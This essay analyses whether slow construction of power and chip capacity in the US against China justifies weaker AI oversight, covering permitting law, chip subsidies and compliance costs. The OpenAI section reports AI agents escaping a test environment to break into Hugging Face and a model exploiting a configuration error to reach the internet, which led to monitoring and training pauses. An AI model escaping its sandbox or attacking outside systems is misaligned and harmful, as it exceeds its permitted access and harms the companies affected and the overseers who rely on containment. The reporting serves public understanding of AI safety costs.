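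Researchers at Epoch AI are less worried. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 newsletter by four of them, with the summary "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says American power generation will "probably" keep up with data centres, because companies willing to pay for the chips will probably be able to pay for the power too. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

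Ostrovsky also points to spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build enough plants to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. If data centres partly shut down during peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, the grid could supply them with another 76 gigawatts. He projects that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, not far below the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025.

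The disagreement is mostly about whether money can buy electricity quickly. xAI's example is weaker evidence than it looks, because its turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply, and large turbines have since become scarce. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be cutting their demand at peak times if it were easy.

On the other hand, compute has kept growing very fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Sales do not prove that the chips are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, but the gap comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and use.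 If a lack of power had left most new chips idle for long, buyers would presumably have slowed their orders.

American companies are waiting for both chips and power. In October 2025, Nvidia reported an expected backlog of $500 billion for its two newest generations of chips, and in March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion worth, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Building power infrastructure faster would help these companies, especially at sites where the chips have already arrived, but beyond a certain point they would run short of chips.

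### What would change if China had more chips

China's power surplus would become valuable if chips stopped being scarce there, which could happen if Chinese output rose. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China expands its production capacity for high-bandwidth memory eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. At Horinger's rate, 18 million would require about 38 gigawatts. The United States would find it hard to supply that much power for one year's chips, but China could do it fairly easily.

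Even this output would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, so power alone wouldn't put China ahead by 2030. Premise 2 therefore depends on when AI becomes decisive. The AI Futures Project expects the critical period in 2027 and 2028 and doesn't expect energy to be a big obstacle by then. But it agrees that China will be in a strong position if slower AI progress delays the critical period until the 2030s. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly and extends them to key equipment.

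China could also get more chips, and much sooner, if the United States relaxed its export rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than any chip it had previously allowed to be sold to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so three million would also be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026.

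Sales started slowly. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for import approval from Beijing. Later that month Huang said the company would resume production. Exporters must also show that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. In September 2026, Nvidia was still barred from selling its most capable chips to China.

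Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce the ratio to ten, and selling China a much better chip then under discussion would reduce it to about two. The projections come from supporters of export controls, and Chinese imports by March were far below the worst case. Still, they show how much the American lead depends on export controls, which are unrelated to construction speed.

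The blog adds that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed AI safety regulation while working to loosen the chip controls. Someone mainly concerned with the race would probably defend those controls, so his record fits the idea that the race is sometimes an excuse for opposing regulation.

### Compute, models and applications

So far "leading in AI" has meant having the most compute, but a country could lead in other ways. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into three levels: compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications of those models, from internet search to factories and weapons.

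Building speed affects AI models only through compute, and is only loosely linked to a lead in them. The blog roughly estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years in models. The AI Futures Project expects a smaller lead, of three to six months through 2028, because the lead depends on how much compute a single developer has. It thinks China could put 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 per cent. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the two sources are not independent. Their estimates differ mainly because only the AI Futures Project assumes that China pools its chips.

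Better research methods can also make up for some missing compute, and they spread quickly because developers learn from one another's published papers, hire one another's staff and sometimes steal secrets. This narrows the gap between the models built in a country with many data centres and those built in a country with few.

Construction speed matters most for applications of AI, particularly physical ones, because a company needs a factory with machines and power before AI can run it. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts having models a year or two behind but tries to apply them sooner, for example in robots, drones and industry. This account rests mostly on personal conversations, though the blog says that two other analysts reached similar conclusions. China is behind in software sales. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the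 AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. China's advantage, if it has one, is in using AI to make and move things.

Most AI oversight applies to models. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not delay a robot factory. Some rules do affect applications. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, required institutions that use AI in important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Astral Codex Ten argues that such rules threaten American competitiveness more than safety tests on models, which it estimates add about 1 per cent to training costs. A government that feared China's lead in physical applications would therefore have little reason to drop tests on models.

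### The industrial explosion

The strongest long-run case for premise 2 comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) start from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress compounds. They expect physical production to accelerate in a similar way, but later and more slowly, because building a factory takes a year or more, while software can be copied in moments.

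In the first of the three stages they describe, AI tells each human worker what to do and reorganises whole firms. They guess that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people who lose office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots, along with the factories and machines they need. The third stage, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale, is the most speculative. A contest between countries could be over before that stage begins.

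Growth in the second stage depends on how quickly the robots can double their number, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers produced output worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so factories that only built more factories would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months, though the expense of building new factories raises the estimate to about a year.

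If the doubling time is D years, the number of robots after t years is

starting number × 2^(t/D).

Suppose country A gets AI that can run factories a year before country B, but A takes two years to double its number of robots and B takes one. Both start with the same number. Four years after A begins, A has four times as many robots as it started with, and B, which began a year later, has eight times as many.

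Experience would then widen the gap. Davidson and Hadshar expect production to get cheaper as manufacturers learn, so that growth becomes twice as fast after every one to five doublings. If it takes three doublings, B now doubles every six months. A year later, B has 32 times its starting number and A has fewer than six times, so B leads in industry even though A reached advanced AI first.

Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They consider why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage at this stage, and whether such regimes could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industrially. They also discuss how an economy twice its rival's size might gain the equivalent of thirty years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. The advantages that Gerring and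 colleagues attributed to autocracies, such as the power to seize land, would matter more in such a world. A two-year dispute over a factory site is a nuisance today, but it would mean missing two doublings if the number of robots doubled every year.

China also has a head start in the relevant industries. It installs more than half of new industrial robots worldwide each year and makes most of the world's solar panels, one of the few physical products whose numbers have doubled about every two years.

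The scenario requires AI that can control machines about as well as people control their hands. The country that builds faster but trails in AI must develop or copy good enough models and obtain enough chips to run them in its factories, so the export controls would still matter. Robot factories must also spread before the leader in AI can turn its software into a decisive military or economic advantage. The leader could also use its better AI to design better robots and plan construction, which might cancel out its rival's head start in building.

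The estimates are also very uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and they give the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will limit growth for long, but admit that if one type of equipment is slow to improve, it could hold everything else back. One reader of the podcast page objected that even a very capable AI might struggle to run an economy without markets, because prices reveal what people want and would be willing to do. If so, a planned economy would have less of an advantage than the scenario suggests.

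Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether any country can gain a lasting, decisive lead in AI. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy advances, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. This counts against the idea that the first country to build AGI wins for good. It also makes one part of Forethought's scenario more plausible, because a country that can soon copy the leader's AI can then compete on how fast it builds. But competitors can also copy factories and robots, though more slowly, so industrial dominance might not last either.

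Even if Forethought is right, a democracy that feared this outcome would need to build factories, power plants and robots faster, and weakening tests on AI models would do little to help. Davidson and Hadshar also give a reason to keep the tests. Many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve it controlling new physical infrastructure, so, other things being equal, a faster industrial explosion would make a takeover possible sooner.

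## Permitting reform and chip subsidies

Premise 3 is that democracies cannot close the gap by building faster. The United States has been trying to. Congress subsidised chip factories in 2022 and exempted many of them from environmental review in 2024. President Trump ordered quicker permits for data centres in 2025, and on 3 December 2026 he signed a law that CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. A democracy can evidently loosen its construction rules, but it is less certain to build much faster as a result, because federal permits are often not what delays AI projects.

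### What a large project must pass

Many data centres never need a federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law, applies to decisions by federal agencies, so it covers a private project only when the developer needs a federal permit, federal land or substantial federal money. The agency then chooses one of three levels of review. If the project is of a type that rarely does serious harm, the agency can apply a categorical exclusion, which involves little paperwork. If it is unsure about the effects, it writes an environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement, a much longer study that the public can comment on.

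Since 2023 agencies have had one year to finish an assessment and two to finish an impact statement, according to BCSE, a clean energy business group. But the whole permitting review of an energy project takes 4.5 years on average, according to a White House figure cited in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that an agency may have to complete an environmental review before it can issue a permit, but other laws generally govern whether it issues the permit.

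A site that burns gas for power usually needs an air permit before construction starts. State and local agencies issue most of these under the Clean Air Act, which gives them up to a year to decide on the largest sources of pollution. Smaller sources can get a permit in weeks. A developer who wants to fill a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act. For small areas, the Corps has standing approvals called nationwide permits, which a developer can often use after about 45 days. Larger areas need an individual permit, which can take more than a year and requires its own NEPA review.

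Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. According to Joule Post, developers were waiting at the end of 2024 to connect about 2,290 gigawatts of power plants and batteries, nearly twice the capacity of all the American power plants then running combined. In June 2026 federal regulators told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centres (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

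A developer also needs permission from the town or county. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, found that most cancelled data centres had failed to get a local or state permit. In 2026 developers cancelled more than 100 projects, worth over $260 billion, after strong local opposition.

| Step | Typical time | What Congress can change |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | up to 1 year by law | deadlines, exclusions |
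| Environmental impact statement | up to 2 years by law, often more in practice | deadlines, scope, exclusions |
| Air permit for gas turbines | two weeks to a year or more | emission standards, but states do most of the work |
| Wetland permit | 45 days to more than a year | size limits, standing approvals |
| Grid connection for a data centre | 1 to 3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | rules for grid operators, approval of new lines |
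| Lawsuit over a review | 1 to 4 years | deadlines, who may sue, what judges may order |
| Local zoning | months, or a refusal | very little without overriding local government |

A developer can work on several of these steps at once, so shortening one does not always bring the opening forward. For a site that relies on the grid,

time to power = the longer of (grid connection) and (permits + construction).

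Suppose a data centre needs 12 months for permits and then 18 for construction, while its grid connection takes 36. The site opens after 36 months, and cutting the permits to 3 months does not change that. If the developer generates its own power until the connection arrives, the site opens after 30 months, and the same cut reduces that to 21. Permitting reform therefore helps a data centre most when it has its own power plant. It can also help indirectly by speeding up new power lines and plants, which shortens the wait for grid connections.

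Lawsuits can delay a project after it has every permit. Resources for the Future, a research institute, studied solar and wind projects that had gone through a full impact statement. Opponents took nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects to court, according to Joule Post. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. If each challenge caused a 15-month delay, lawsuits added an average of about five months to these solar projects and seven or eight to the wind projects. The effect could be smaller, because opponents probably choose the largest and most disputed projects, which would be slow anyway. It could also be larger, because agencies that fear a lawsuit write longer reviews for every project.

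The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, reached a much higher figure. It examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, and found that litigation delayed energy projects by an average of 3.9 years. Cases that reach an appeals court are among the longest, so this average reflects the worst disputes more than typical ones.

### The December 2026 law

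Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

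Its sharpest changes concern lawsuits. Opponents used to have up to six years to challenge a review and now have 150 days. Only people who raised the issue during the public comment period and allege direct harm can sue. A judge who finds a review unlawful can send it back to the agency for correction but can no longer cancel the project's approval or halt the work in the meantime. According to Joule Post, the limit on who can sue applies only to projects whose comment period falls after the signing.

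The Act should also lead to fewer reviews. It narrows the definition of a "major federal action", which requires a review, and adds categorical exclusions. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) lists examples from the Senate bill, including certain work on gas pipelines, geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. States lose some of their power to block gas pipelines and power lines under the Clean Water Act. For certain projects they must decide within nine months, and they need clear and convincing evidence to refuse.

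For AI developers, the grid provisions may matter more. Utilities and grid operators must plan and build a much larger network, and the federal government gains more power to approve interstate lines. Heatmap thinks the grid could again become the fastest way for a data centre to get power. That will take time, since a long line takes years to build even with every permit. Agencies also have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that they need more money to do permitting well.

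The Act tightens the rules for data centres in one respect, by requiring them to pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need, so that other customers don't bear the cost if a project fails. The rule concerns power lines and other grid equipment more than the electricity itself. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit Ratepayer Protection* describes an earlier pledge by AI companies to bear these costs voluntarily, which the Act turns into a legal duty. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under the old policy.

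The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that the new rules could double a data centre's energy costs and raise the total cost of a project by 10 per cent, according to Heatmap. A developer might still come out ahead. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, doubling the price of electricity cost the owner of an American site $441 million and a year's delay $543 million. If the cost of delay rises evenly with time, the owner breaks even when the Act brings the opening forward by

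441 ÷ 543 × 12 = about ten months.

The Act does not appear to touch AI oversight. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) sorts the original bill into twelve topics, including transmission, mining, hydropower and endangered species, and none concerns AI models. The closest provision requires data centres to report their energy use, which reveals nothing about the models they run. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026), which summarises the final law, also lists a tax break for victims of sexual assault who receive damages, but nothing on AI. Congress thus passed a major construction reform without giving up any test or disclosure rule for AI.

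The Act's supporters mostly talked about electricity bills, jobs and clean energy rather than the race with China. Labour unions and much of the clean energy industry backed it. The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council, other large environmental groups and many tribes opposed it. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centres, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap cites. This may have backfired. Vaughan reports in *Permitting Reform Helps AI Buildout, Even With Tech Playing the Villain* that longtime advocates of building more energy infrastructure were thankful that Big Tech had given Congress a villain.

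### The 2025 order on data centre permits

Trump had already done some of this without Congress. In July 2025, on the day he published the AI Action Plan, he signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that would draw more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. He told agencies to look for NEPA exclusions that could cover such projects and to create new ones. He also told the Defense Department to offer sites on military bases, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*. Under the order, agencies are to presume that federal aid does not trigger a NEPA review if it makes up less than half of a project's cost.

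The Army Corps has since written a nationwide permit that explicitly covers AI data centres on small wetlands, according to the Compute Law Blog. The blog adds that a federal programme for coordinating permits can save roughly 18 months, a figure from the council that runs the programme. *NEPA Permitting for AI Power* describes a 2025 change that lets developers of any kind of project pay 125 per cent of the expected cost of a review to get an assessment within 180 days or an impact statement within a year.

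These measures apply to few data centres. Fewer than 1 per cent of proposed American projects are on federal land, according to Heatmap, and a federal exclusion does not exempt developers from state laws such as California's environmental review act. But the federal government can sometimes get round a local refusal. When Boulder City in Nevada blocked a data centre in 2026, the Bureau of Land Management sought to let the developer build on federal land next to the town.

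The order also revoked a January 2025 order in which President Biden had offered AI developers leases on federal land. In return, developers had to meet conditions, including cooperating with federal evaluations of the security risks of models developed there. Trump's order removed those conditions. Little oversight was lost in practice, because nobody had yet built a data centre under Biden's terms, but in this case loosening the rules on construction also loosened oversight of models.

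### Chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in them. Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent in 2025. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards worth more than $30 billion, most of it for Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. American spending on the construction of electronics factories rose roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2024.

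Most of the large projects then ran late, for different reasons:

- TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab by a year because of a shortage of skilled workers, though its chief executive also complained about permits.
- Samsung planned to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024 and moved the date to 2026, reportedly because it had too few customers.
- Intel announced a site in Ohio in 2022 and hoped to start production there in 2025. It now expects to do so in 2030 or 2031 and says it wants to match its spending to demand.
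- Micron hoped to start building near Syracuse, New York, in 2024. It broke ground in January 2026, after officials had finished a long environmental review.

Of the four projects, only Micron's clearly lost time to environmental review. TSMC, Samsung and Intel had all started building before they received their subsidies, so a review of the subsidy could not have delayed the start. Permits explain only part of Micron's delay. In late 2025 the company said it expected its first New York production in about 2030, and it blamed a shortage of construction workers for much of the change in schedule. VerWey found that American fabs take longer to build than East Asian ones, but he counted from the start of construction, when a company already has many of its permits, so his finding does not show how much permitting delays projects.

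Congress exempted many subsidized chip plants from federal environmental review. Accepting a subsidy could subject a privately owned fab to review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and companies feared this would delay them by years. In October 2024 Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, sponsored by Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican. Under the act, a CHIPS subsidy does not trigger a NEPA review if construction starts by the end of 2024, if the aid consists only of loans or loan guarantees, or if grants cover no more than a tenth of the project's cost. The companies still need air and water permits. Micron needed federal permission to fill wetlands on its site, so it would have faced a review even if its subsidy had been exempt.

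The exemption may have prevented later delays, but it came too late to explain the boom in factory building. The subsidies and tax credits are a more likely cause, though they could not supply customers or trained workers. The economists Réka Juhász and Nathan Lane argue in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy* (2024) that such policies usually fail when a government attempts more than its politics and administration can support. They describe how Thailand tried to promote exports in the 1970s without enough capable officials and had little success. It then invested in its ability to design and monitor the policy, and exports boomed in the 1980s. On this view, a democracy can use subsidies to speed up construction, but it has to fund competent agencies as well as factories.

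### What the reviews protect

Environmental reviews and permits also protect people, and some of the strongest objections to the December 2026 law come from tribes. Under the National Historic Preservation Act, federal agencies must consult tribes about sacred places and burial grounds before they approve a project. Barrington (2026) writes in *BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations* that the bill weakened this duty. The bill used the words "may consult," which made consultation optional when an agency identified the places at stake. Officials could also decide that other considerations outweighed the harm, and a tribe could no longer ask a court to stop a project that broke the law. An order to correct the paperwork comes too late if a builder has already dug up a burial ground, because it cannot be restored.

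Supporters replied that the bill would write consultation into law and so protect it from a rule a federal council was drafting, which would have cut it back further. Tribes that want faster energy development were not persuaded. Buffalo's Fire's *'Oil and gas' tribes begin voicing opposition to BAAJA* (2026) reports that the MHA Nation in North Dakota, whose reservation has many oil wells, and the Northern Arapaho Tribe also insisted on stronger consultation.

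In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre without an air permit. The county health department accepted this, reasoning that the turbines were temporary and would stay for less than a year. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, had counted 35 turbines at the site. Many stood near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry and high rates of asthma.

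Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, rose by 79 per cent near the site after xAI arrived, Time reported in 2025. Average levels rose much less. The city's tests found no dangerous pollution, though critics noted that the tests did not measure ozone. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with limits on emissions.

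That permit took about six months, longer than the 122 days xAI had needed to open the data centre. Here an environmental rule would have delayed a developer, and it would have protected the neighbours during the delay. The December 2026 law would not have changed this case much because, according to EconoTimes, the four environmental laws it amends do not include the Clean Air Act. However, it could make such sites easier to supply with gas, since it eases permits for pipelines.

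In other cases, delay seems to protect nobody. The Breakthrough Institute found that agencies won 71 per cent of the NEPA challenges to energy projects that reached appeals courts. Oil & Gas Journal's *US House passes permitting-reform bill; Senate still must act* quotes an industry representative as saying of the opponents, "It's the delay they are after." A long lawsuit can end a sound project if its investors give up waiting, and many of the affected projects are wind and solar farms that would reduce pollution.

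Environmental groups call it a "persistent myth" that NEPA reviews are the main cause of permitting delays, according to Latitude Media's *House passes SPEED Act, a first step toward broader permitting reform*. The figures are consistent with their view, since grid queues and local refusals hold up many projects that never go through a full NEPA review. The law can still affect a project when the agency wins in court, because an agency that expects a lawsuit may study a river crossing more carefully, and a developer may move a road before anyone sues.

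The two sides are partly talking about different provisions. A 150-day deadline to sue is a small burden on a careful opponent and removes years of uncertainty for the builder. Taking away a judge's power to stop work is harder to defend, because the judge then can't stop it even when the opponent is right.

### Effects on AI oversight

Any relief the December 2026 law brings to AI oversight will come slowly. If the decisive years of the AI race are 2027 and 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, power lines that open in the 2030s will help little.

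Permitting reform could also lead to weaker AI oversight, because legislators could easily apply its methods to AI. They could set a short deadline for testing a model, limit who may challenge its release, and let a developer keep selling it while correcting a faulty safety report.

So far, though, politicians and companies have often treated permitting and AI oversight separately. Biden exempted the fabs in October 2024 while his executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (January 2025) recommended faster permits for data centres "while protecting our other interests". In 2025 Anthropic proposed that the government speed up NEPA reviews and lease federal land to data centres so that they could avoid local zoning, and it also endorsed a California law that makes developers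 publish their safety plans.

Trump loosened both permitting rules and AI oversight. But he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, six months before his order on data centre permits, so permitting reform cannot have set the precedent for that decision. The argument for permitting reform also rests on half a century of reviews and lawsuits, while AI oversight is too new to have a comparable record of delay.

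The new law may also help show whether power shortages lead companies to seek exemptions from AI rules or only give them an excuse. If companies that have enough power keep asking for the same exemptions, the shortage was probably not their main reason.

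## What AI oversight costs in time and money

Premise 4 is that looser oversight would save enough time to make up for slow construction. Rules on AI cost companies money, but that does not always delay their research. A rule slows progress only if it uses up something that is limiting progress at the time.

Suppose a developer has plenty of money but is waiting for chips, as many American companies are. A new law requires it to publish safety reports, so it hires twenty lawyers to write them. Their salaries reduce its profits but don't delay its next model, because the money could not have brought the chips any sooner. If the law instead required the developer to use a tenth of its chips for safety tests, the next model would be delayed.

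### What different rules use up

| What the rule uses up | Examples | Could it slow a lead in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | published safety policies, incident reports | very little, unless it occupies senior researchers |
| Compute | tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring during training | yes, when chips or power are short |
| Days before release | government or outside tests of a finished model | it delays users and revenue, while research can continue |
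| Freedom to deploy | blocked releases, yearly assessments by hospitals or employers | it can slow applications, and research less |
| Freedom to train | licences, pauses | yes, directly |

Staff time is cheap for the largest developers, except for that of leading AI researchers. They are so scarce that Mark Zuckerberg made job offers as high as $1 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. A rule that filled their days with paperwork could slow a developer even if it cost little money.

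### The 1 per cent estimate

Scott Alexander tried to put a number on the cost of AI safety laws in Astral Codex Ten. He had in mind California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills asked the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government about dangerous results. His estimate has four steps:

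1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on public models. He puts their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million.
2. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. The tests would therefore add about a thousandth to the cost, or less.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1 per cent.
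4. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for what he expects safety campaigners to ask for next, which is audits by outsiders and a way to verify where chips are.

If the United States can train a model with ten times as much compute as China's best, and rules raise the cost of training by 2 per cent, the advantage shrinks to

10 ÷ 1.02 = 9.8 times.

Alexander thinks that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, the rules cost

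log(1.02) ÷ log(10) = 0.9 per cent of that lead,

or three to six days. A data centre that opens a year late would set its owner back much further.

The first and third steps are rough guesses, and the second was a forecast. If training GPT-6 cost a tenth of Alexander's lower figure, the tests alone would add 1 per cent, and by the same reasoning the whole burden would be 10 per cent. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that governments adopt ten such measures. Ten successive increases of 10 per cent would multiply the cost of training by 2.6, cutting a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold, a loss of five to ten months. His conclusion therefore depends on there being few rules, each adding little to the cost of training.

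Both bills are now law, and the European Union has published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Complying with any of the three mainly takes staff time and some compute. Neither state requires official approval before a developer releases a model. Developers that sign the EU code must do more testing, often using outside testers, and submit a safety report by the time of release, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

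Companies rarely publish their compliance costs, but a rough estimate is easy to make. A developer that hired 100 people at $500,000 each to deal with all three sets of rules would spend $50 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Even that overstates how much the law adds, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before California required them, and they would presumably keep doing some of this work if the state repealed its law.

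### What safety measures cost OpenAI

OpenAI's experience in 2026 provides harder evidence. In July its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

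*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development for safety reasons. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size, so the lost training time probably mattered more.

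OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The new monitoring uses computing power continuously, because other AI systems monitor the models as they train and work. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. If a developer with a fixed number of chips monitored everything it did, its useful compute would fall by a sixth, and a tenfold advantage would shrink to 8.3 times. By the same method as before, that would set the developer back one to two months. The true loss of compute must be lower, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing this way, but it could still be several times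 Alexander's 2 per cent.

Slow construction can also make monitoring hold back research. A developer with spare electricity can pay for more chips to run the monitors. If slow construction has left a developer with no spare electricity, it has to run the monitors on chips it would otherwise use for research.

However, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this kind of monitoring. OpenAI chose it after its models had attacked other companies, so repealing those laws wouldn't free the compute that the monitoring uses.

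### A 30-day test

The American vetting order of June 2026 provides for a wait of a month or less before release. How much time and money a developer loses to a wait like this depends on what the developer is allowed to do in the meantime.

METR measures progress by the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. In 30 days it therefore grows by a factor of

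2^(30/110) = 1.21.

A developer that stopped all work for 30 days would miss about 21 per cent growth in the length of tasks its best model could do. If that model could do 27-hour tasks, roughly the longest for any public model in November, a rival that started level would reach nearly 33 hours in that time.

The doubling time is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) estimated that since 2024 it had been 109 days on an older set of tasks and 89 days on a newer one. The shorter time would raise the loss caused by a month's stop from 21 to 26 per cent. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real research work than on benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more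 slowly between June and October than such extrapolations imply. If he is right, the loss in useful ability is less than 21 per cent.

The same thirty-day stop is equal to about 4 to 8 percent of the American lead if that lead is one to two years, as Alexander estimates, but about 17 to 33 percent if it is three to six months, as the AI Futures Project expects.

A developer doesn't have to stop work while a model is tested before public release, though. It can keep training, and its own researchers can use the finished model, which has become important. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders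 can't easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if the finding is correct, a rule that delays only public release doesn't affect the main source of the acceleration. A rule that kept a developer's own staff from using the model would cost far more time and money.

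If a developer finishes a model every four months and trains the next one during each 30-day test, it still finishes three models a year, and the public always gets them one month late. If it had to stop work during each test, every model would take five months, and progress would slow to 80 per cent of its former speed. The time horizon would then grow about sixfold in a year instead of tenfold.

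A month-long test before release still delays the developer's income from the new model, customers' access to it, and the developer's chance to learn how people use it. But foreign competitors also can't study the model's answers until it is released. Abolishing such a test would bring each release forward by at most a month and would speed up research very little.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

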